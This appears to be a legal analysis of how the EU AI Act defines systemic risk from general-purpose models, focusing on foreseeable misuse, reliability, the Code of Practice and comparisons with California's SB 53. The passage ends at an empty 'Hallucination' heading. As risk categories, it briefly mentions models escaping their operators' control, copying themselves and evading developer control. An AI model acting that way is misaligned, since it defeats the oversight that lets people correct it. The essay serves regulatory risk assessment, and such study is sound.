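# Reasonably foreseeable misuse and model reliability in the systemic-risk assessment of general-purpose AI

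## The European rules on systemic risk from general-purpose AI

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Part of it covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT. Companies that supply the most capable of these models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, which are, roughly, risks of large-scale harm. The Act defines these risks partly by their "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects". Misuse and the model's reliability (how consistently it does what it is supposed to do) are among the conditions that influence them.

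A ladder manufacturer can roughly predict how people will misuse a ladder, but the developer of a general-purpose AI model cannot list in advance everything that customers will do with it, because the same model may draft contracts, write software and answer questions about chemistry. No court has yet decided what "reasonably foreseeable" requires of such a developer. For now, the answer has to come from the text of the Act, official guidance and older bodies of law that use similar words.

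### Models, systems and the companies that supply them

The Act has one set of rules for AI models and another for AI systems. Under *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, a general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different downstream products. According to *Recital 97*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that uses a language model to generate its replies.

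A provider is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether free or for a fee. A downstream provider builds an AI system on a model. Suppose one company trains a model, a software firm builds a medical-records assistant on it, and a hospital uses the assistant. The first company is the provider of the model, the software firm is a downstream provider, and the hospital is what the Act calls a deployer. A company can hold two of these roles. For example, one that builds a chatbot on its own model has the obligations for the model as well as any that apply to the system.

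Many firms fine-tune models made by others, training them further for a particular job. This rarely makes a firm the provider of a new model. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission sets the threshold at modifications that use more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

The AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" for AI systems but not for models. Under Article 3(13), it is the use of an AI system outside its intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus, but left the definitions of misuse, risk and provider unchanged (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

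### What counts as a systemic risk

Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. A one-in-ten chance of 100 injuries and a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 injuries both come to ten expected injuries. The definition does not require multiplication, and a provider might reasonably treat the second case as worse. It does require considering both probability and severity, since a terrible outcome may be a small risk if its probability is negligible, and a frequent error may be a small risk if it is trivial.

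A systemic risk, under Article 3(65), has to meet several further conditions.

A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, so the threshold rises as those models improve. A model at the frontier in 2024 may be well behind it two years later, and on a literal reading its capabilities would then no longer be high-impact. Commentators disagree about how closely a risk must be connected to those capabilities to count as "specific" to them.

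The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market. The Act is internal-market legislation, which presumably explains why even a threat to public health must affect the market to count. The impact can result either from the model's reach, meaning very wide use, or from its actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects, whether these fall on fundamental rights, public health, safety, public security or society in general. Reasonably foreseeable effects are harms that have not happened yet but that a careful provider should anticipate. Grammatically, "reasonably foreseeable" qualifies the effects, and the definition does not mention whether the use that leads to them was proper.

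Finally, the risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the provider through downstream providers to deployers and users. If a model has a flaw that lets users extract dangerous instructions from it, every product built on the model may inherit the flaw. By contrast, an error in one firm's user interface normally stays in that firm's product.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large group of independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses "systemic" in a narrower sense than the AI Act does. It divides the risks of general-purpose AI into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, and limits systemic risks to the broad social effects of widespread adoption, such as those on the labour market. The Report classifies the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon as misuse, and the risk that a model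 escapes its operators' control as a malfunction, but both can be systemic risks under the Act.

### Which models the rules cover

*Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, sets out two routes by which a model can come under the systemic-risk rules. The first covers models with high-impact capabilities, which evaluators establish with technical tools such as benchmarks. Because that is laborious and open to dispute, a model is presumed under Article 51(2) to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total, unless the provider shows otherwise. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the form that computers typically use for fractions. The threshold is a hundred times the 10^23 operations that the Commission uses as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose.

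Computation is only a proxy for capability, because better algorithms can produce a more capable model from the same number of operations. The Commission must therefore amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

Under the second route, the European Commission can designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model on the first route. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts. The Commission lists the number of users, scalability and access to tools among the criteria. A model below the computation threshold can therefore still be subject to the full obligations.

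The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. In the notification, it can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities despite meeting the threshold. According to the European Commission, a provider whose arguments succeed is released from the extra obligations when it learns of the decision. If the arguments fail, the obligations apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so contesting the classification does not delay them. The Act exempts some open-source models from certain documentation duties, but not those with systemic risk.

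### The four duties and the place of misuse and reliability

The obligations themselves are in *Article 55*, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it. Under Article 55(1), a provider of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, which includes adversarial testing, where testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources;
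- keep track of serious incidents and report relevant information about them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with an adequate level of cybersecurity.

Foreseeability matters mainly for the second duty, which covers risks that may stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use. The provision does not limit "use" to intended or authorised use. Placing on the market includes the provider's choices about release, such as whether to let anyone download the model or to offer it only through a service that the provider can monitor.

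The meaning of "development" is less clear. Article 2(8) of the Act, which Osborne Clarke also reproduce, exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Yet Article 55 requires an assessment of risks that development may cause, and the Commission says the obligations begin when the model meets the computation threshold, which will often be during training. One way to reconcile the texts is to read the exemption as protecting research in general, while requiring a provider that brings a model to market to account for the risks of the whole process. The Act does not expressly settle the point.

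The terms "misuse" and "reliability" come from *Recital 110*, in the European Commission's online edition, and do not appear in Article 55(1). Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but recitals do not themselves impose duties.

The first of Recital 110's three sentences gives an expressly incomplete list of systemic risks. It uses the phrase "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" twice, first for major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors and serious consequences for public health and safety, and then for effects on democratic processes and on public and economic security. The list also includes the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content.

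According to the second sentence, systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach and can arise throughout its lifecycle. The sentence then lists factors that influence these risks, starting with "conditions of misuse" and "model reliability". The others include fairness, security, the model's autonomy, its access to tools, how the provider releases it, and how easily someone can remove its guardrails. Most of these factors are properties of the model or choices by its provider, but misuse depends mainly on what other people do.

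The third sentence lists concerns drawn from "international approaches", including intentional misuse, unintended problems of control, lower barriers to making chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves. The recital therefore mentions misuse both as an influence on risk and, in its intentional form, as a concern in its own right, but it mentions reliability only as an influence.

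A model does not pose a systemic risk merely because it is unreliable. A chatbot that occasionally invents a book title is unreliable, but the consequences are usually slight. If a model with the same error rate operates equipment in many power stations, its errors may raise the probability of a major accident, and that accident is the effect the provider has to assess. The provider likewise assesses how possible misuse of the model changes the probability or severity of a harm that meets the definition in Article 3(65).

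A binding duty to assess misuse and unreliability probably comes from the phrase "including their sources" in Article 55(1)(b). If they are sources of systemic risk, a provider has to assess them under that article. This is a natural inference from reading the recital and the article together.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 leaves most of the method unspecified. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, supplies much of the missing detail. Its Safety and Security Chapter ("the Code") covers systemic risk. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025), providers that sign commit to identifying systemic risks, analysing them, deciding whether they are acceptable, and proceeding only if they are. Estimates of probability and severity may be numerical or qualitative.

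Signing the code of practice is voluntary, but according to the European Commission, most of the relevant providers have signed. Under Article 55(2), providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request. A provider that follows neither must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

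Under Article 55(2), compliance with a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity, so far as the standard covers the obligations, whereas a provider "may rely" on a code. According to the Code's statement of objectives, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a signatory could in principle follow every measure and still breach Article 55. Departing from the Code is not in itself a breach of the Act, and a company that never signed can comply fully by other means.

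### Enforcement

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises compliance. For legal purposes, a reference to either body is a reference to the other.

The AI Office can request information, demand access to a model to evaluate it and require a provider to mitigate a risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows access to the model's source code and its weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its behaviour). Access may match any level that the provider's own employees have. The European Commission can also have the provider switch off logging of what the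 evaluators do. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, it can keep a model off the market on a prima facie finding of infringement, before it opens formal proceedings.

*Article 101*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, sets the maximum fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, and €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Grounds for a fine include infringing the Act, giving misleading information and refusing access to a model. The Commission must consider any commitments the provider made under a code of practice when setting the amount, which gives signatories a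 modest advantage. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The European Commission says that its first tool is informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and that it holds its formal powers in reserve. It soon used the mildest of those powers, the request for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. It is less certain that the AI Office has the staff for more demanding work. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain that found the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

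The European Commission's guidelines on these rules show how it intends to enforce them, but they do not bind the courts. The Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

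## What "reasonably foreseeable" requires

Neither the AI Act nor the Code's glossary defines "reasonably foreseeable". The usual legal test is what a careful provider in the same position should anticipate, whether or not the actual provider did. Several related terms have different meanings.

| Term | When a harm fits the term | Difference from "reasonably foreseeable" |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | Nothing rules the harm out | Much wider, since it includes harms that a careful provider would have no reason to consider |
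| Probable | The harm is likely to happen | Narrower, since careful companies also anticipate unlikely harms, as airlines anticipate crashes |
| Known | The harm has already happened or is certain to | The Act covers past and present harms separately, as "actual" effects |
| Actually foreseen | This provider did anticipate the harm | Depends on what one company thought, not on what it should have thought |

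Schuett (2022), in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, distinguishes known from foreseeable risks when analysing the draft Article 9, which requires risk management for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. Schuett takes "known" to cover whatever an organisation could find out with reasonable effort, since otherwise a company could avoid the duty by staying ignorant. A relevant entry in a public database of AI incidents would be enough to make a risk known. On this reading, a risk is foreseeable if it has not yet occurred but someone can already identify it.

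The drafting history of Article 9 also suggests that a risk can be reasonably foreseeable without being probable. According to *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023), the Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted to limit the article to risks "most likely to occur". The European Parliament proposed "reasonably foreseeable risks". The final article covers known and reasonably foreseeable risks, so the legislators chose not to adopt the Council's wording based on likelihood. This evidence is indirect because Article 9 does not apply to general-purpose models, but there is no obvious reason to give "reasonably foreseeable" a narrower meaning in Article 3(65).

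### How the Code uses the phrase

The most detailed evidence for general-purpose models is the Safety and Security Chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account to date of how the EU expects developers to test their models against foreseeable harms. Independent experts drafted the Code and it does not bind the courts, so it can support an interpretation of the Act but not settle one. Foreseeability matters at these points in particular:

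- **Recital (b).** Providers should consider, "as reasonably foreseeable", the architecture of the systems that will contain the model, the other software involved, and the computing resources available when the model runs.
- **Measure 1.1.** Providers sort risks into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do. They estimate when they "reasonably foresee" having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, with its assumptions stated.
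- **Measure 4.2.** A provider must take measures before proceeding if the risks are unacceptable, or if it is reasonably foreseeable that they soon will be.
- **Measure 7.2(2).** Before release, the provider sends the AI Office a Model Report that justifies accepting the model's risks. The report includes the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.
- **Appendix 2.2.** A model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one gets lighter treatment. To qualify, the provider must not reasonably foresee any materially different risk scenario. There must also be no known difference between the models that could foreseeably increase the risk to a material extent.

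Under recital (b), what is reasonably foreseeable includes products that other companies build with the model. A model that fails a laboratory-planning task on its own may succeed once a customer connects it to scientific databases and lets it work for several hours. If that use is foreseeable, testing the model on its own is not enough.

Measure 1.1 shows that a provider can reasonably foresee something while being quite unsure when it will happen. Under Appendix 2.2, a provider can rely on having foreseen no new scenario only after it has completed the risk identification process.

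Recital (g) invokes the precautionary principle, which in EU law supports preventive action when the science is uncertain. The principle applies particularly where data are too scarce or too poor for a complete assessment. Providers should then extrapolate from current adoption rates and the direction of research to identify risks. If the number of users doubles every six months, for example, the provider should consider what could happen with four times as many users in a year. The recital concerns the identification of risks, and a provider may still find a risk identified this way acceptable.

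### Foreseeable by whom

The standard is objective, so a provider's ignorance or optimism is no defence. But if employees discussed a harm in emails before it happened, the provider will find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

It is harder to say how much expertise the careful provider has. Signatories of the Code commit to evaluation and risk-modelling methods that are at least state of the art, defined in the glossary as the forefront of research, beyond best practice. Their evaluation teams combine technical skill with knowledge of the relevant risk, which a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field would indicate. A team evaluating biological-weapons risk therefore needs people who understand pathogens as well as people who understand language models. Under the Code, 20 business days is an appropriate period for most evaluations.

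A provider that has not signed could argue, with some basis in the text, for a lower standard, because Article 55 expressly requires state-of-the-art protocols and tools for evaluating models but not for assessing risks. It would be awkward, though, to evaluate a model with state-of-the-art tools and then assess the risks with less expertise than the results call for.

The provider also has information that outsiders lack. It can test a version of the model without safeguards, read reasoning that the public cannot see and study usage records. A misuse may therefore be foreseeable to the provider before any outside expert could predict it. The Code allows small companies to submit less detailed reports, but it does not state that fewer harms are foreseeable to them.

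### Foreseeable when

Foresight is a continuing duty. Signatories carry out a full assessment before they place a model on the market and lighter evaluations at chosen points throughout its life. They must update the Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to believe their justification has been materially undermined. For their most capable models, they generally send an update at least every six months.

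Providers also have to look ahead. In the Model Report, a provider describes the techniques it intends to use to develop the model over the next six months. When it reviews its safety framework, which sets out its general procedures, it considers how it expects people to develop and use its models over the next 12 months. These periods indicate how far ahead the drafters thought a provider could usefully plan, but they do not limit what is foreseeable.

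A regulator has to judge each of a provider's decisions by the knowledge available when it was made. Suppose a provider releases a model in March and researchers publish a new way to misuse it in June. The June paper bears on whether the provider should have changed the model or its safeguards in July, but it does not show that the provider should have foreseen the misuse in March. If the provider let people download the model, it cannot retrieve their copies in July, so its foresight in March matters more.

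### How much detail

Whether a harm was foreseeable depends heavily on how one describes it. Almost anyone can foresee that "someone will misuse the model", so a provider would always fail a test that described the harm this broadly. The provider would always pass if the test required it to foresee that a particular person would use the model to attack a particular water company on a particular day, because nobody can foresee that.

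The Code points to a level in between. Its signatories develop systemic risk scenarios, which describe how a risk might materialise, and then model the pathways that lead to the harm. In a useful scenario for the water company, a small group without specialist training might use the model to find a flaw in control software common to many utilities, write an attack and shut down the pumps. The provider does not need to name the group or the utility.

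The Code requires scenarios that are "appropriate", including in their number and detail, but does not fix the level of detail. A practical minimum follows from Appendix 3.2, which covers model elicitation (getting a model to perform at its full ability in a test). Evaluators must at least match the elicitation skills of the misuse actors in the scenario, which they can do only if the scenario indicates what kind of people those actors are and what resources they have. A scenario too vague to design a test from does not meet this minimum.

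### How low a probability

The Act sets no minimum probability for a harm to count as foreseeable. Schuett proposes, as a rule of thumb, that the greater a risk's potential impact, the more effort a provider should put into foreseeing it. On this view, a provider should find it extremely difficult to show credibly that a catastrophic risk was unforeseeable.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what the probability is a probability of. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that the chance of harm in one interaction with an AI system may be tiny while the chance of some harm during a year of use is high. Suppose that each conversation with a model has a one-in-100-million chance of causing a certain harm, and that people hold a billion conversations with it in a year. The expected number of harmful conversations is ten. If the conversations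 are independent, the probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁸)^(10⁹) ≈ 1 − e⁻¹⁰,

or more than 99.99%. A provider that reported only the first figure would give a misleading impression of the risk.

Someone who estimates probability purely from observed frequency would assign zero to an event that has never happened. A Bayesian would avoid this by starting from a prior estimate and revising it as evidence arrives. Gasiola and colleagues warn that a company could exploit the frequency-based method by collecting little data, which they call a form of "risk hacking". A cautious provider can instead report an upper bound on the failure rate. If 3,000 test conversations produce no failures, the upper bound at the usual 95% confidence level is about one in 1,000, which would mean about a million failures over a billion similar conversations.

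Gasiola and colleagues also argue that the Act implies a "severity-first" approach, in which assessors consider how bad a harm would be before considering how probable it is. Their evidence comes mostly from the rules that classify AI systems, including prohibitions, so it applies to general-purpose models only by analogy. The approach still suits foreseeability well, because a low probability reduces a risk and may make it acceptable, but does not justify leaving a grave harm out of the assessment.

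### California's "foreseeable and material risk"

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, uses similar language with firmer limits. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the governor signed the act on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

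The text of the statute, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's activities with a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of three things:

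- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 omits the word "reasonably", as does the EU's Digital Services Act in its rules for large online platforms. The omission may matter little, because a court is unlikely to expect a developer to foresee what no careful developer could. SB 53's other limits have a greater effect. For example, AI-assisted election manipulation could be a systemic risk in Europe but would fall outside California's definition if it caused no deaths, injuries or property damage.

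The statute also excludes some risks even when they are foreseeable and material: risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The European definition has no such exclusions, so a provider there must consider these matters when it estimates the risk.

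The California legislature states in its findings that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". This is close to Schuett's rule of thumb, although it appears in a statement of intent and not among the duties. New York's RAISE bill, as it stood in autumn 2025, was narrower. It required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Legislators in the United States, like those in the EU, have thus treated "foreseeable" and "probable" as alternative standards.

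### Whether the standard has any limit

One could argue that the European standard has no limits. A general-purpose model has countless uses, and some harm from each is foreseeable, at least in general terms. A provider must assess every foreseeable harm, so it would have to assess harm from every use, which is impossible.

Under the Code, providers start from harms, so they do not have to work through a model's countless uses one by one. Signatories always assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They also look for other risks within five broad types, such as risks to public health. Thousands of differently worded requests for help with malicious software may lead to the same few scenarios, which the provider can assess.

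The premise about general terms relies on the vagueness discussed above. It is foreseeable that a recipe assistant will sometimes give bad advice and that some of it may make someone ill. This is a systemic risk only if there is a plausible pathway to large-scale harm, and most everyday uses have no such pathway.

The final premise misstates the duty, which covers only foreseeable harms that also meet the other conditions in Article 3(65). The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code wanted the Commission to enforce that limit. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they say they wrote for only about 5 to 15 providers and ask the Commission to make clear that the obligations apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. Their view is not law, but it shows that the drafters did not mean the Code to cover every foreseeable harm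 from every model.

Proportionality further limits how much assessment providers must do. Under recital (c) of the Code, the degree of scrutiny should match the size of the risk, and providers need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) finds a similar balance in the rules for high-risk systems and compares them with the safety-engineering principle that a company should reduce risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

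Part of the argument still holds, because a provider cannot know that a risk is insignificant without at least briefly examining it, and so must screen a wide range of harms. The Code's examples include risks to public mental health, the environment, non-human welfare and the distribution of power. Recital (i) also calls for interpretation in light of the Code's purpose, which may widen a provider's commitments as models change.

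Providers lack a clear rule for when to stop looking for new risks. Schuett, who noticed the same gap in Article 9, writes that companies need to know when they can stop, but that a company that causes great harm should not escape responsibility by calling it unforeseeable. One workable rule, based on the test in Appendix 2.2, would let a provider stop when qualified people using current methods no longer find any materially different scenario. The provider would start again when the model, its uses or the evidence changed. This rule is not stated in the Act or the Code, but it is consistent with the text of both.

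### Judging foresight after an incident

Often a harm will already have occurred when the AI Office asks whether it was foreseeable. Psychologists have good reason to think this distorts the answer, because people tend to see past events as more predictable than they were (hindsight bias).

Baruch Fischhoff ran the classic experiments in 1975. Participants read about 150 words describing a historical or clinical event, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and then estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Fischhoff told one group nothing about what had happened. He told each of four other groups that a different outcome had occurred, so most of these groups received false information.

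In all 24 comparisons, people who believed that an outcome had happened gave it a higher probability than people who did not know the outcome. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points, and the odds roughly doubled. The proportional increase was greatest for the outcomes that had seemed least likely beforehand. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as if they did not know the outcome. The average difference was still 9.2 points, not significantly smaller than in the first experiment.

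Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. FORRT, a project that tracks replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures on its page *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. Results from other recent studies also conflict. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, average estimates for the actual outcome were 60.7% under hindsight instructions and 49.5% under foresight instructions. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, by contrast, participants rated outcomes as less foreseeable once they knew them, although their memories of their own predictions still shifted towards what had happened. The bias is probably real, but its size and form depend on the task.

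The experiment closest to a regulator's work is by Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*. They divided 76 Stanford undergraduates into three groups, each of which watched slides and listened to a roughly 30-minute recording about a drawbridge in Duluth. One group heard a planning hearing and decided whether the city should pay an operator during the winter, when debris under the bridge might cause a flood. The other two heard a trial after such a flood had damaged a bakery, and decided whether the city should have hired the operator. Kamin and Rachlinski kept the evidence otherwise as similar as they could. In one of the trials, the judge also warned participants about hindsight and told them to consider other ways events could have turned out.

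*When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (Temple Law School, 2023) reports that 24% of the planning group favoured hiring the operator, while 56.9% of the trial groups thought the city should have done so. The judge's warning made no significant difference. The participants were students deciding a simulated case, and specialists at the AI Office may do better. But expertise alone is unlikely to remove hindsight bias, since Kamin and Rachlinski cite earlier studies that found it in surgeons and other physicians judging medical cases.

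Telling a regulator's officials to ignore the outcome is therefore a weak safeguard. Documents from before the incident are more useful. The Model Report records which risks the provider considered, how it tested for them and what would have changed its conclusions. The AI Office could give the report to outside experts who do not know about the incident and ask them which further scenarios a careful provider would have examined. A court would find this difficult because a jury can hardly avoid learning of the accident. A regulator can do so more easily, at least when the incident has not been widely reported.

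Outcomes also deserve some weight. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, treats them as possible evidence of how probable an event was beforehand. If users misuse a model in the same way 50 times in its first week, the misuse was probably never unlikely. A single incident is much weaker evidence. Even strong evidence that a harm was likely does not establish that the provider could have known this.

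### Three difficult cases

A misuse that has appeared only in a research paper is normally foreseeable if a competent literature review would find the paper, since literature reviews are one of the methods the Code suggests for gathering information about a risk. The provider may reply that the researchers used a smaller model or unrealistic conditions. Those are good reasons to estimate a low probability, or to repeat the experiment on its own model, but not to leave the misuse out of the assessment. Foreseeability is less clear if the paper appeared two days before release, because the provider might reasonably have missed it. A provider that did miss it would need to consider it soon afterwards.

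Whether a misuse is reasonably foreseeable is usually easier to judge if it has already happened with a competitor's model. The Code requires signatories to consider information about similar models, including serious incidents and near misses. A model is similar if the provider assumes, from the information available to it, that the model has materially similar capabilities, tendencies and access to tools. Better safeguards may make the misuse less likely on the provider's own model, but they do not make it unforeseeable. If neither the competitor nor the AI Office has disclosed the incident, the provider cannot learn from it, although it may have other grounds to anticipate the same misuse.

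The hardest case is a misuse that nobody had described. It can still be reasonably foreseeable, because signatories must include open-ended testing that looks for unexpected behaviour. Many new misuses also combine familiar elements. If a model can imitate voices and hold long conversations, a careful provider should anticipate its use in telephone fraud even if no one has reported a case. A misuse was not reasonably foreseeable at release if it depends on an ability that no reasonable test would have revealed, and a provider with good records of its testing can argue this convincingly. A provider that skipped the open-ended tests will have little evidence that they would have missed the ability, and it may have breached its duty to evaluate the model even if they would have missed it.

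## Which foreseeable effects count as systemic

A provider may foresee a harm and still have no duty to assess it under Article 55, which covers only systemic risks. Besides foreseeability, the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) sets three conditions: the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the Union market, and be able to spread at scale across the value chain. "Specific" is the hardest to interpret, and a strict reading could exclude false statements and bias, two of the most familiar problems with AI models.

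### Market impact and spread

The market filter, if read literally, could exclude a serious harm that has little economic effect, such as false statements that ruin many private reputations. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, consider a purely economic reading, which would fit the law's legal basis in the EU's power to harmonise the internal market. They prefer a broader reading, in which fundamental rights are part of the legal order that makes up the market, so serious damage to rights also damages the market.

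The text gives them some support, since the impact may be "due to" negative effects on fundamental rights. But this wording also implies that the market impact is a further result of those effects, and Hacker and colleagues concede that a provider or regulator must still show it. They want the EU to delete the market-impact condition. The condition may exclude little in practice, because large-scale harms usually have economic costs. For example, employers that use biased hiring software miss the best candidates, and biased credit scoring keeps capital from sound borrowers.

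A biased model that underlies hundreds of recruitment tools easily passes the value-chain filter, but an unfair cut-off score that one firm sets in its own tool fails it, no matter how many applicants the tool rejects.

### Three readings of "specific"

Hacker and colleagues distinguish three ways to read the requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities:

- On the category reading, only the most advanced models pose that kind of risk at all.
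- On the level reading, other models may pose the same kind of risk, but its probability and severity, taken together, are markedly higher in the most advanced ones.
- On the presence reading, the risk need only come from a capability that the most advanced models have, even if lesser models have it too. Generating text would be enough.

Suppose an old model gives a novice slight help with a biological weapon and a new model gives a great deal. Of the three readings, only the category reading excludes this risk. If both models are equally likely to leak personal data, only the presence reading includes the risk of leaks.

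The category reading is the easiest to reject because it would exclude many of the risks that Recital 110 gives as examples, since older models already offer some help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons. Legislators are unlikely to have written a definition that excludes their own examples.

Choosing between the other two readings is harder. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition but conclude that the level reading prevails, though some of their reasons are better than others.

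They point out that Article 3(2) defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, which makes it a matter of degree. This counts against the category reading but is compatible with the presence reading. They also cite Recital 110, under which systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities. However, the recital adds that these risks also increase with a model's reach, and it describes how they vary without making an increase a condition for a risk to count as systemic.

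The Code provides some evidence against the level reading. Appendix 1.2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, divides the features of systemic risks into essential and contributing characteristics. Specificity is listed as essential, while the fact that a risk "increases with model capabilities" is listed as only contributing, like the speed with which it can materialise or the difficulty of reversing it. If "specific" simply meant that more capable models pose more of the risk, the drafters would have had little reason to list the increase separately as a contributing characteristic. The level reading could still be consistent with this list if specificity requires a marked increase and the contributing characteristic covers any increase, but the Code does not make that distinction explicit.

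Hacker and colleagues also argue that the Code and the Commission's guidelines were written with advanced capabilities in mind. The Code is weak support for this, because the capabilities in Appendix 1.3.1 are an open list of possible sources of risk that includes tool use and the processing of several kinds of data as well as offensive cyber capabilities. The guidelines matter more because the Commission enforces the Act, although they do not bind the Court of Justice. According to Hacker and colleagues, the guidelines rest on the assumption that high-impact capabilities are specific or unique to the most advanced models.

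The best argument that ordinary text generation is not a high-impact capability comes from Article 51, which identifies such capabilities through benchmarks and presumes them when a model's training used more than 10^25 operations. This approach would make little sense if ordinary text generation counted, since models trained with far less computation can do it.

The level reading is the most plausible of the three, though the case for it is closer than Hacker and colleagues suggest. A defender of the presence reading could answer that Article 51 selects models while Article 3(65) selects risks, and that legislators may have wanted the makers of the largest models to assess all their large-scale risks. CDT Europe, a digital-rights group, takes roughly this position in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), arguing that the scale of these models amplifies existing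 risks, so a further test for each risk is unnecessary. But Article 3(65) does contain a further test, and the presence reading leaves the word "specific" with almost nothing to exclude.

Whether the duty covers a risk also depends on which earlier models serve as the baseline. Suppose the yearly chance of a certain harm was 0.1% with the leading models of 2024, rose to 1% with those of 2025, and is still 1% with those of 2026. The 2026 models pose ten times the risk of the 2024 models, but no more than the 2025 models. With 2025 as the baseline, the duty would no longer cover the risk, although it had not fallen. Hacker and colleagues describe a similar "moving target problem", in which a model loses its classification because better models appear, while its own risks stay the same. Comparing each new model with models well behind the frontier would reduce the difficulty, but it would not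 answer their more basic objection that less advanced models can also do widespread harm, as image generators have done with sexualised deepfakes.

Providers should also make the comparison without safeguards. Otherwise an effective safeguard could make a risk non-systemic and so end the duty to maintain that safeguard. Hacker and colleagues come close to accepting this result when they suggest that a model with near-perfect guardrails might not qualify as a model with systemic risk. Their suggestion is hard to reconcile with Article 51(1), under which high-impact capabilities are enough for a model to qualify. It could also leave nobody obliged to check that the guardrails still worked.

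### Hallucination

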